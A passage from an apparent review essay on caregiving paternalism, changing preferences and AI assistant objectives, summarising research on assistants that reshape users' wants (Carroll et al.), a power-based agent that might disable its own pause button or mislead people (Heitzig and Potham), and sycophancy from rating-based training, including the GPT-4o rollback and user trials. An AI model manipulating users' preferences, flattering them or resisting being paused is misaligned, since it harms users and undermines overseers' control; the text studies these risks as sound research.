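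Appealing to a person's future goals works best for young children, because they have not yet formed most of the goals they will have as adults. It works less well for adults. A smoker may be grateful next year to the friend who stole his cigarettes, but his gratitude would show at most that he benefited, not that his friend had a right to take them. It would be weaker evidence of benefit if the interference had changed what he valued.

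A person's higher purposes become important when his behaviour is a poor guide to what he cares about. Christian discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from his behaviour and then helps him pursue them. By default, such a program would help a compulsive gambler to gamble. To avoid this, someone has to decide which of the gambler's purposes are the higher ones. His wife can appeal to his own ranking if he has asked her to keep his bank card, but if she relies only on her own admiration for thrift, she may be substituting her purposes for his.

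An objective idea of well-being could justify the most interference, since it would let a carer overrule an informed adult about what makes his own life good. Christian mentions the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who has shown that wanting and liking are distinct systems in the brain, which helps explain how people can crave things they don't enjoy. But this finding doesn't establish that anything is good for a person regardless of how he responds to it, because liking is also a response. Mill's warning that outsiders make mistakes is especially relevant here, because the carer can no longer use the person's reactions to correct them.

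Christian also thinks that true care should help people stop needing it. In Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt", a family lives in a house that does everything for them, and the son is appalled at having to tie his own shoes. His father has already removed a machine that paints pictures so that the boy will learn to paint. Granting every request can make someone dependent too, and some refusals build competence. A caregiver who looks far ahead has to consider how granting or refusing a request will affect what the person can later do for himself.

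### A procedure for three refusals

Each time someone refuses care, the caregiver can ask whether he has the capacity to make this decision, how much is at stake, whether he could recover from the effects of waiting or of acting, which effective option would restrict him least, and when to review her decision.

The law of England and Wales requires some of these steps. Under section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (as revised to May 2024), carers must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help him decide before they treat him as unable to. According to the Act's official notes, these steps could include moving him somewhere comfortable or bringing in an expert to help him express his views. Carers may not treat him as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". If he lacks capacity, anything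 they do or decide for him must be in his best interests, and they must first consider whether a less restrictive option would work. Derby City Council's public guide, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, explains that capacity concerns a specific decision at a particular time. The same man may be able to choose his lunch but not his treatment, or to choose his treatment in the morning but not at night.

A seven-year-old girl has a decayed tooth and won't open her mouth for the dentist. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 doesn't cover her because it applies to the care of people aged 16 and over (Cheshire East Council, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*). The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child does cover her, and it requires that her best interests be a primary consideration, alongside her right to express her views if she can form them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Children's Rights*).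 She can tell her parents that she is afraid of the needle, and they should listen, but she probably can't weigh ten minutes of fear against months of toothache.

Feinberg thought children have rights that adults must keep safe for them until they grow up. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that he called these *rights-in-trust* and compared the person who protects them to a trustee. Cutting off a baby's legs would violate the baby's right to walk later, although the baby cannot walk yet. The trustee protects these rights partly against the child herself, so a parent may refuse to let a seven-year-old give up learning to read.

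Losing a tooth, however, would close off hardly any of the girl's possible futures. The main reason to fill the tooth is to spare her pain. This supports Millum, who argues in *No right to an open future* that the justified claims people make by appealing to such a right rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. Feinberg's comparison with a trustee is still useful for thinking about when control should end, since a trustee eventually hands over what she has been looking after.

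A spreading infection needs prompt treatment, but a small cavity can wait a week or two. If there is time, the dentist can let the girl hold the mirror, choose the day and raise a hand to make him stop. Sedation might come next, and holding her down last, if at all. A parent who looks only a week ahead may just want the tooth filled, but one who looks thirty years ahead has to consider whether the girl will ever go to a dentist willingly again, and so has more reason to be gentle. After the visit, her parents can ask what frightened her most and give her more say in the next one.

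An old woman with a serious infection has become delirious, or suddenly confused by illness, and keeps pulling out the drip that delivers her antibiotics. This alone doesn't show that she lacks the capacity to decide, because a clear-headed patient might pull it out too. The nurse should find her hearing aid, reduce the noise and explain what the drip is for. If she still can't understand the explanation, or remember it long enough to weigh it, she lacks capacity for this decision now, and the nurse has to act in her best interests.

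The infection could kill her, but an hour without the drip may do little harm, so there is usually time to try mild measures first. Perhaps she could take tablets instead, or the nurse could wrap a bandage over the tube so that she stops noticing it, or ask her daughter to sit with her. Physical restraint should be a last resort. *Joint Crisis Plan in Mental Health Settings* cites evidence that restraint and seclusion harm psychiatric patients and have no demonstrated therapeutic benefit. That evidence comes from another kind of ward, and restraining this woman would at least let the antibiotics work, but in her confusion she may be just as frightened as a psychiatric patient.

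Delirium often comes and goes, so the nurse should ask again whenever the woman seems clearer. If she then understands the treatment and refuses it, her refusal counts. If she has nobody to speak for her, an independent advocate must be involved in decisions about serious treatment, according to East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The nurse may act because the woman cannot decide for herself at the moment, so the advice is the same whether the nurse considers her well-being over the next week or the next thirty years.

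The man with the broken hip who refuses exercise is competent, because he can understand, remember and weigh what the nurse tells him and communicate his choice. His decision may be unwise, but the Act's rule on unwise decisions bars the nurse from treating that as proof that he lacks capacity, or from questioning his capacity only because he disagrees with her calculation. The Act's best-interests principle covers only people who lack capacity, so her 3,000 units are not a legal reason to overrule him.

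The stakes are high enough to justify a serious effort by the nurse to change the man's mind. She should ask why he is refusing, correct any mistake about the exercises, and tell him plainly how he may be walking in five years. She could give him a painkiller half an hour beforehand, shorten the first session, or suggest a two-week trial. She might also book him in every morning unless he cancels. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this a *nudge*, because it makes the better choice more likely without removing the other one or making it much harder to choose. Conly objects that nudges manipulate people and still let them choose badly. The nurse can make this one less manipulative by telling the man why she has booked him in.

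The caregiver should not lie to the patient, or withhold painkillers until he gets up. He can change his mind, and a short delay does him little harm unless he loses muscle. She should therefore ask again the next day, and soon after that, but not so often that he agrees just to be left alone.

### Ulysses contracts

Some people ask others in advance to overrule them. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' deadly song, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Mental health patients can make similar arrangements, known as *Ulysses contracts* or *self-binding directives*. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann et al., 2023) describes them as documents in which patients consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment under specified conditions. A woman with bipolar disorder might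 write that if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, doctors should admit her to hospital even if she objects at the time. She cannot revoke the directive during such a crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* treats this as one of the main differences between a self-binding directive and an ordinary advance directive.

The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in a study of Dutch patients and professionals. An independent doctor must assess the patient's capacity, and the directive must state when involuntary treatment should begin, what it should consist of and how long it may last. But legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, and by then the woman may have no savings left. When Scholten and colleagues compared the three systems, neither Germany nor England and Wales had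 specific legislation, although patients in England could use an advance statement to inform the professionals who decide on admission.

These contracts raise the question of whether the self who signs or the self who resists has authority. One reason to favour the earlier self is that the woman wrote her directive when she could think clearly, and people often write such directives after living through several episodes and their consequences. If mania has taken away her capacity to decide about treatment, her refusal is not a competent judgement to weigh against the earlier one. She also gave her consent, so it is doubtful that the doctors meet Dworkin's second condition for paternalism. Unlike Margo, she will probably recover, so she can look back on what they did and rewrite the directive.

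The argument is much weaker if she is still competent when she resists. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that people usually intend such contracts to apply when the patient is probably legally competent. She can then reason both when she signs and when she resists, and by the later time she may have learned something new, such as what this particular ward is like. Scholten and colleagues hold that clinicians may not override a competent refusal. But clinicians who wait until she has clearly lost capacity may miss the early stage at which the directive would help most.

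Directives also go out of date. Wilkinson imagines a man of fifty who, in his twenties, rolled dice to decide that he would refuse resuscitation and then never looked at his directive again. Wilkinson suggests that a directive the patient has not reviewed for a certain period could stop being binding and become only evidence of what the patient once wanted.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent of whom favoured self-binding. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82 per cent were in favour, and nearly nine in ten of them said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Of the 65 opponents, 40 per cent said that their thinking when ill could be valid. About a third of the 565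 had been detained involuntarily.

The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6 per cent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed it, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. The question was also about following an advance care plan during an illness, and it didn't mention forced admission.

Some evidence suggests that advance planning reduces coercion. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* reports two meta-analyses in which advance directives and crisis plans cut involuntary admissions by 23 and 25 per cent. However, *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, a systematic review, reports that nine of eleven controlled studies found no significant difference in hospital admissions of all kinds. Both results could be correct if planning leads some patients to accept admission voluntarily.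 These figures are for advance planning in general, so they do not show whether a clause that binds the patient helps or harms.

The man with the broken hip could also write a contract on Monday, asking the nurse to make him exercise on Thursday even if he begs her to stop. On Thursday he is in pain but clear-headed, and he knows more about the exercises than he did when he wrote the contract. The nurse can show it to him, ask whether he still wants to walk at his daughter's wedding, and offer to try again after a painkiller. If he still says no, she should let him rest.

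## People whose preferences change under care

So far the nurse has tried to satisfy the man's wants, argue with them or respect them. Given enough time, she can also change them. Suppose he wants to walk to the river again, and her objective is to satisfy his wants as fully as possible. She can spend months helping him walk that far, or persuading him that the river is dull and his armchair is all he needs. She has no reason to try persuasion if she plans only a week ahead, because his wants won't change that quickly. Planning ten years ahead gives her a reason, because once he wants only the armchair, she can satisfy him every day with almost no effort.

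Some of these changes are welcome. A physiotherapist may teach a reluctant man to enjoy exercise, and parents shape much of what their children want and may also partly shape how patient they are. A caregiver therefore can't resolve never to change anyone's preferences, and she needs a way to judge which changes count in her favour.

### "He will thank me later"

Many caregivers would point to the person's later gratitude. Chwang (2009) notes in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that Gerald Dworkin described a parent's interference as a wager that the child will come to see its wisdom, and called this "future-oriented consent". Chwang argues that people can consent to something after it has happened, but he denies that gratitude amounts to consent. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a scorpion has crawled into it, you can be glad he did and still make him pay for your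 wet belongings. Chwang takes consent to mean not minding, in the sense of giving up the right to complain. He counts the worry that later consent would license mind control among the most serious objections to his position.

That worry arises whenever a treatment causes the person to approve of having had it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be delighted with them. She would be glad she took it, but her gladness would be unreasonable, so it gives her no reason to take the drug.

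In her harder cases, the gladness is reasonable. Parents of a deaf baby are deciding whether to give him a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear. Without it, he will probably grow up happy, with friends and interests that his deafness has shaped. His parents will love him as he is and be glad of their choice. But if he had grown up hearing, they would probably have been glad of that choice too. Harman points out that gladness would then support both choices, and they can't both be right. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, adds that someone can reasonably be glad of the life she has even if another would have been better for her, because she doesn't identify with the person she would have been.

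The nurse may be in the same position. If the man exercises, he may thank her at his daughter's wedding. If he rests, he may spend the next year playing cards with new friends and thank her for leaving him in peace. She learns little from his thanks in either case unless she knows how he would have felt about the other outcome.

Gratitude is better evidence when the person judges by standards he already had. Harman stays in to work on a paper instead of going to the cinema, and expects to be glad tomorrow that she did. She already cares about the paper tonight, so her gladness won't depend on new values. Similarly, if the man wanted to walk at the wedding before anyone treated him, his thanks afterwards suggest that the treatment served his own aim.

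### Adaptive preferences

People can also come to want less without anyone persuading them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes *adaptive preferences*, which adjust, without the person noticing, to what he or she can get. His model is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes badly malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to expect better. A caregiver who measured only how well their wants were satisfied would have concluded that they needed little help and that the programme harmed them by making them discontented.

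A caregiver who dismissed every adapted preference would insult many disabled people. A man who can no longer walk far may have discovered chess and be living well. One test is whether he would accept an operation that let him walk again. If he would, he still values walking, even if he has stopped talking about it. If he would decline because he'd rather play chess, his contentment is harder to dismiss, though a man who has lost hope might decline too. The cause of the change also matters. Staff who take away a man's walking frame to save themselves trouble can't justify this by pointing out that he no longer asks to go out.

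### Bykvist and Pettigrew on choosing between selves

Sometimes a person's ideals change, and neither the old ideals nor the new ones are obviously a distortion. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her later, and asks her to regard the man who begs as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

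Unlike a patient who has asked doctors to overrule him during an illness, the nobleman is competent at both times and may never return to his earlier view. If his wife is guided by gratitude, she will let him keep the estates, because the older man is the one who will be there to thank her. If she keeps her promise to the younger man, his wishes at twenty-five will override his wishes at fifty. Parfit thinks she may see herself as still bound, because only the young man could release her and he no longer exists.

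In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers a woman who would prefer to be single if she married, and would prefer to be married if she stayed single. Whichever she chooses, she will wish she had chosen the other. Her preferences also make it hard to say which life is better for her. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns of incoherence if preferences determine what is better for someone while desires determine what is good for her. Suppose that as a wife she would like her life but prefer single life, and that as a single woshe would hate being single. Her preference as a wife implies that single life is better for her. But her desires in each life imply that marriage would be good for her and single life bad, and a bad life can't be better than a good one.

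Bykvist's solution is to judge each life only by how she would feel about it while leading it. If she would rate marriage at 4 as a wife and single life at 7 as a single woman, she should stay single, even if she would rate marriage at 9 as a single woman.

This rule favours whichever life makes a person easiest to please. If the man with the broken hip would rate walking to the river at 6, and would rate his armchair at 8 once the nurse had talked him out of walking, the rule ranks the armchair higher. Bykvist asks what would be prudent for the person himself, so he need not say that the nurse may talk the man out of walking. But a designer who used his rule as an agent's objective would reward the agent for lowering people's standards.

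Pettigrew also counts the values people would have in lives they don't lead. In *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022), he treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. An outcome's value is a weighted sum of the values that all the selves in that history give it. Each self deserves some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more, but the person is otherwise free to favour his present self.

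In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man rates a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but if he adopts a child he will rate parenthood at 128. If he gives his present self three-quarters of the weight and his future self the rest, parenthood is worth 38 and a child-free life 12, so he should adopt. In another example, a man rates parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120, but if he became a parent he would rate them at only 12 and 8. He would favour adopting beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. But with the same weights, parenthood is worth 99 and a child-free life 120, so he should not adopt. Relying on his approval before and after would wrongly lead him to adopt, because it doesn't measure how far all his ratings would fall.

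Pettigrew would let a government nudge someone only if the weighted values favoured the nudge both before and after the change, and only if the government had good evidence of the weights the person uses, or would use if he thought about it. When a person has no settled view, Pettigrew objects to a powerful body steering him towards ends he would not have chosen. A caregiver whom someone depends on every day also has this kind of power.

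It is difficult to choose the weights for a person's present and later preferences. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Fernando, who can irrevocably pledge a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando may reasonably favour his present values because he is more closely connected to his present self. Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits, but Burri thinks she could reasonably favour her later, more generous self. Pettigrew's theory allows this too, so it gives Fernanda little guidance. A caregiver who chose the weights for her could justify either decision.

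### Alice and her assistant

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine the same problem in AI systems. In their main example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues then suppose that its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and that it learned to soothe her worries about her health because this satisfied her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, although this would have horrified her when she made the first request.

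Standard models of reinforcement learning have one reward function, which gives every step a fixed score. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions, where R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it turns situation s into situation s′. The cognitive state includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the situation, so she may later give the same event a different score. If one policy is best by every reward function she could come to have, the agent can follow it. Otherwise, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and the designer has to decide which θ to use when scoring each step.

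Invented numbers for Alice illustrate how much depends on that decision. She starts out health-minded and stays that way unless the assistant soothes her for a month, which makes her permanently carefree.

| What the assistant does in a month | Health-minded Alice's score | Carefree Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| Provides healthy meals | 6 | 2 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Orders fast food and soothes her | 1 | 8 |

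Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. With these numbers, they lead to different plans for a year.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Best plan for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Alice as she is each month | Fast food, by 89 to 72 |
| Final reward | Alice as she is at the end | Fast food, with 96 |
| Initial reward | Alice as she was at the start | Healthy meals, by 72 to 12 |
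| Natural-shifts reward | Alice as she would have been each month without the assistant | Healthy meals |
| Constrained real-time reward | Alice as she is each month, if the plan leaves her development unchanged | Healthy meals |
| Myopic reward | Alice as she is this month, with no later months counted | Healthy meals |
| Privileged reward | One version of Alice, whom the designer picks | Depends on the designer |
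| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each with a veto | Nothing |

Under real-time reward, the assistant accepts a score of 1 in the first month to get 8 in every later month. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have this kind of objective. Final reward encourages influence even more, because it ignores Alice's original objection. Even with a horizon of one month, soothing her scores 8 and the alternative scores 6. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to training language models on people's ratings of finished answers. A model can raise those ratings by flattery.

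Initial reward protects Alice only because she started out health-minded. If the developers had recorded her preferences when she was carefree, the assistant would keep ordering fast food even if she later decided for herself to eat better. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking her again from time to time may not help, since the assistant may have shaped her answer by then. Initial reward can also lead an agent to change someone. In another example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one even if he is miserable.

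The natural-shifts reward would let Alice change her mind at her own pace, but the assistant would get no reward for helping her reach wiser preferences than she would have reached alone. The constrained objective forbids any change in her that would not have happened anyway. This could rule out a therapy program that made her less anxious, and in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, it left the agent with nothing to do. A myopic agent will still influence people if doing so immediately increases its reward, as when a misleading headline gets a click. A privileged reward works if the designer picks the right version of Alice, but deciding which version is right is the original problem.

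The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, allows only plans that every version of Alice finds at least as good as having no assistant, and chooses one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Health-minded Alice vetoes a year of fast food, which she scores at 12, and carefree Alice vetoes a year of healthy meals, which she scores at 24, because both score a year without help at 60. No mixture of the two satisfies both versions, so the assistant does nothing. It could help if they disagreed less. For instance, if both scored having no help at 4 a month, they could both accept eight months of healthy meals and four of fast food.

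Pettigrew's weights would protect Alice in this example. If the health-minded Alice has three-quarters of the weight, a typical later month is worth 2.75 with fast food and 6 with healthy meals. But if soothing raised her enjoyment of fast food above 21 a month, fast food would score higher, so the weights would not protect her from an assistant that can create a strong enough craving.

Changing the horizon does not reliably solve the problem either. Under real-time reward, healthy meals score higher over three months (18 to 17), but fast food scores higher over four (25 to 24). In simple problems like this one, the person can change only once and cannot change back. For such problems, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon will always lead the agent to change her if her average score after the change would be higher than the best average without it.

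A longer horizon can also reveal harm. Suppose the fast food makes Alice ill after ten months and she scores every month after that at 0. Healthy meals still score higher over horizons of up to three months and fast food over horizons of four to twelve, but from thirteen months on healthy meals score higher again. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, to avoid clickbait that attracts attention but later reduces trust. Carroll and colleagues use these opposite effects to explain why some researchers have recommended short horizons to avoid manipulation while others have recommended long ones.

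They also show that a designer can't identify manipulation from the numbers alone. If Alice is instead a patient who dislikes exercise, the 1 could be her score for the first month of training, the 8 her score once she enjoys it, and the 6 her score for watching television. The arithmetic is the same, but most people would want the physiotherapist to go ahead with the training. The designer therefore has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

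These examples are deliberately small, and they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows how Alice's preferences would change and what it would mean for the assistant to do nothing, both of which are hard to establish with real people. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

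### Keeping many goals within reach

A caregiver who can't decide which preferences to serve might try to keep the person able to pursue whatever he comes to want. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that AI systems can reshape what people intend, so designers should treat long-term human agency as a separate aim. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) develops a similar idea into a full objective.

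Their agent forms no beliefs about what a person actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that he might have, and estimates for each the probability p that he would reach it if he tried, given his mistakes, his knowledge and what other people do. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment, his power at a given moment is

W = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

If the man with the broken hip can reliably get to any of four places, his power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If each trip succeeds only half the time, the squares of the four probabilities add up to 1, and his power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives the agent a reason to make a few options dependable before it adds unreliable ones.

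The agent then combines its measures of everyone's power in a way that favours those who have least. It will not take away one person's last choice between two options to give more to someone who already has such a choice. It adds up the results over time with a discount factor, so the designer still has to choose how much the future counts.

An agent with this objective gains nothing directly by making Alice easier to please, because the objective doesn't include her actual tastes. It also doesn't add options without limit, since people choose badly when they have too many. In all five training runs in a small simulated world, Heitzig and Potham's program learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way without knowing where the person wanted to go. They call for tests with real people and for independent attempts to find flaws.

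They acknowledge some troubling side effects. The agent might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach more goals. It might disable a button that would destroy or even pause it, because people can do less without its help. It could also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it understands.

Counting goals also leaves out how much each one matters. If the designer treats every television channel as a separate goal, a man in bed with twenty channels counts as more powerful than a man who can walk to ten places. Alice's first request is also a problem for this measure, because she asked her assistant to take an option away.

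The objective fails most clearly for a dying patient who wants comfort. Suppose he can reliably choose among eight ways of spending an afternoon, which gives him 3 bits of power. Strong sedation would relieve his pain but leave him only one. If the agent offers sedation, he gains a ninth choice, sleeping without pain, which raises his power by less than 0.2 bits today. If he accepts and stays sedated, he loses 3 bits on every afternoon he has left. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to provide the means of self-harm only when the person will most probably not use them to harm themselves. Lasting sedation counts as self-harm by the agent's measure, so the agent may withhold the drug because he would take it.

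A parent has good reason to keep options open for a four-year-old, who has most of his life ahead of him and can't yet say what he will want as an adult. That reason is weaker for a dying man who asks for comfort, because he can say what he wants and has little time left to change his mind. His nurse should give his request far more weight than the number of things he could still do.

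## Judging long-run benefit from short-run evidence

A nurse who sedates a dying man can tell within the hour whether his pain has eased. If she persuades a man with a broken hip to exercise, she sees him wince that day, but she will have lost touch with him long before anyone knows how well he walks thirty years later. Her objective covers his whole life, but nearly all the evidence about her work reaches her within days. She has to judge her work by something she can observe soon, and if she chooses the wrong measure, she will serve a shorter horizon than she intended.

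The long-run benefit of an AI assistant is harder to judge. A user can rate an answer seconds after reading it, but the developer may never find out whether the user followed the advice or how things turned out.

### How ratings shorten the horizon

When developers train an assistant on people's choices between pairs of answers, they usually first train a program called a reward model to predict those choices. The assistant then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

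In the standard version, if a share q of raters prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores ln[q/(1 − q)] more. Suppose the assistant was at first equally likely to give either answer. If training runs to its optimum, the odds of the preferred answer become

[q/(1 − q)]^(1/c)

where c is the strength of the penalty. For example, 70 per cent of raters might prefer a reassuring answer to a candid one.

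| Strength of the penalty, c | How often the assistant reassures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

A mild preference among raters for short-term benefit can become something the assistant does almost every time, even if nobody decided to ignore long-term effects. A thoughtful rater may lengthen the horizon by choosing the answer she expects to serve the user best. But she is guessing about a stranger's future after a few minutes' reading, and nobody tells her later whether she guessed right.

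*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for assistants optimised for well-being, describes a user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the assistant tells him that the other person is probably just busy, which comforts him and may be true on any given evening. Over several weeks, though, this reassurance can lead him to put off looking honestly at the relationship, and rating each answer separately would not detect the delay. Even if he told the developers a year later that he wished he had seen the relationship clearly sooner, they would have to work out which of several hundred answers had contributed to the delay.

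In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) call this narrow focus on immediate preferences *alignment myopia*. They review possible long-run costs to people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. In each area, they find that the benefit comes early, when ratings can capture it, while the suspected harm builds slowly. For example, someone who lets an assistant write a difficult report is pleased today but may be worse at writing reports next year. They don't claim that training on ratings is the only cause, and much of the research they cite is recent.

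In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in routine tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

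The new reward and the user trial both measured people's immediate reactions, so the trial was a poor check on the reward. The company caught the problem quickly only because the flattery was crude enough for people to complain. Users would be less likely to complain about an assistant that was slightly too agreeable for years.

### Trials of flattering answers

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, is a useful test case because people can enjoy it while it harms them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how common it is. Eleven leading models endorsed users' past or proposed actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged all these posters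 to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. Half were randomly assigned a model that endorsed their actions, and the other half got one that disapproved. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated their model's answers as better and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again.

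A developer who trained on those ratings would choose the flattering model. But the trial does not establish that the flattering model's users fared worse later, because it measured intentions straight after one conversation and did not check whether the quarrels lasted longer. It also had no neutral model, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving one. And since the conflicts were real, some of the people who refused to apologise may have had no good reason to do so.

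*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, who either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or used none. Users of the flattering assistant felt better after each conversation than the other users did, and they felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. But at the end they rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 among users of the neutral assistant, though they spent just as much time with other people.

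The difference is small, and the comparison is with a neutral assistant, so it does not show whether these people would have been better off with no assistant. The assistants also kept no memory between conversations, and one that did might have a stronger effect. Still, the ratings after each session and the later measure gave opposite results.

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels and asked which they would like to continue with. The flattering one was the choice of 54.6 per cent. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. So letting users choose a style would not by itself protect them from flattery, although the minority who want to be challenged could avoid it.

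### Trials of advice and of going without

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. About 95 per cent answered a second survey two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, as did more than 60 per cent of those whose advice had high stakes.

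The people who had talked about problems had no better well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. Straight after the conversation, their well-being was slightly worse, by 0.09 on a combined score, but by the second survey the gap had shrunk to 0.02 and could easily have been zero. Early feedback can therefore make a conversation look more harmful than it is. A developer who stopped measuring after 20 minutes would have concluded that talking about problems was bad for people, when the dip was only temporary.

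The one favourable result came when the assistant had some background information about the person. People then followed its advice a little more often, and their well-being at the second survey was 0.05 higher than that of people whose assistant had no such information. This only brought them level with the hobby group. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did. It also tested only a single conversation, filtered out harmful advice, and relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

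In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages.

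Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. People in this group also met more people face to face and reported more support from others, without working any less. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked an assistant. But their emotional state and wider well-being did not change significantly.

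Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by about 0.18 standard deviations each, though neither difference had been significant at the end of the two weeks of abstinence. If these late effects are real, a study that stopped then would have missed them.

There are several reasons for caution. In the main trial, 14 per cent of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26 per cent of the others, and the follow-up had only 442 respondents. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for missing answers, but no adjustment can fully correct for people who left for unrecorded reasons. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group earned a bonus of $80, while the others earned less than $6. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect three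 times as large as the one they found, and small effects that barely reach statistical significance are often overestimates.

Everyone in the trial had said they would give up AI for $40 a week. That may be a fair measure of how much they valued the convenience, but hardly any of them could have known how using AI affected their loneliness. The result does not show that they should stop using assistants, since less loneliness is only one part of well-being and they also lost two weeks of help.

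The longest of these trials followed people for about five weeks, so designers have no randomised evidence of how an assistant affects its users over five years.

### Longer studies without random assignment

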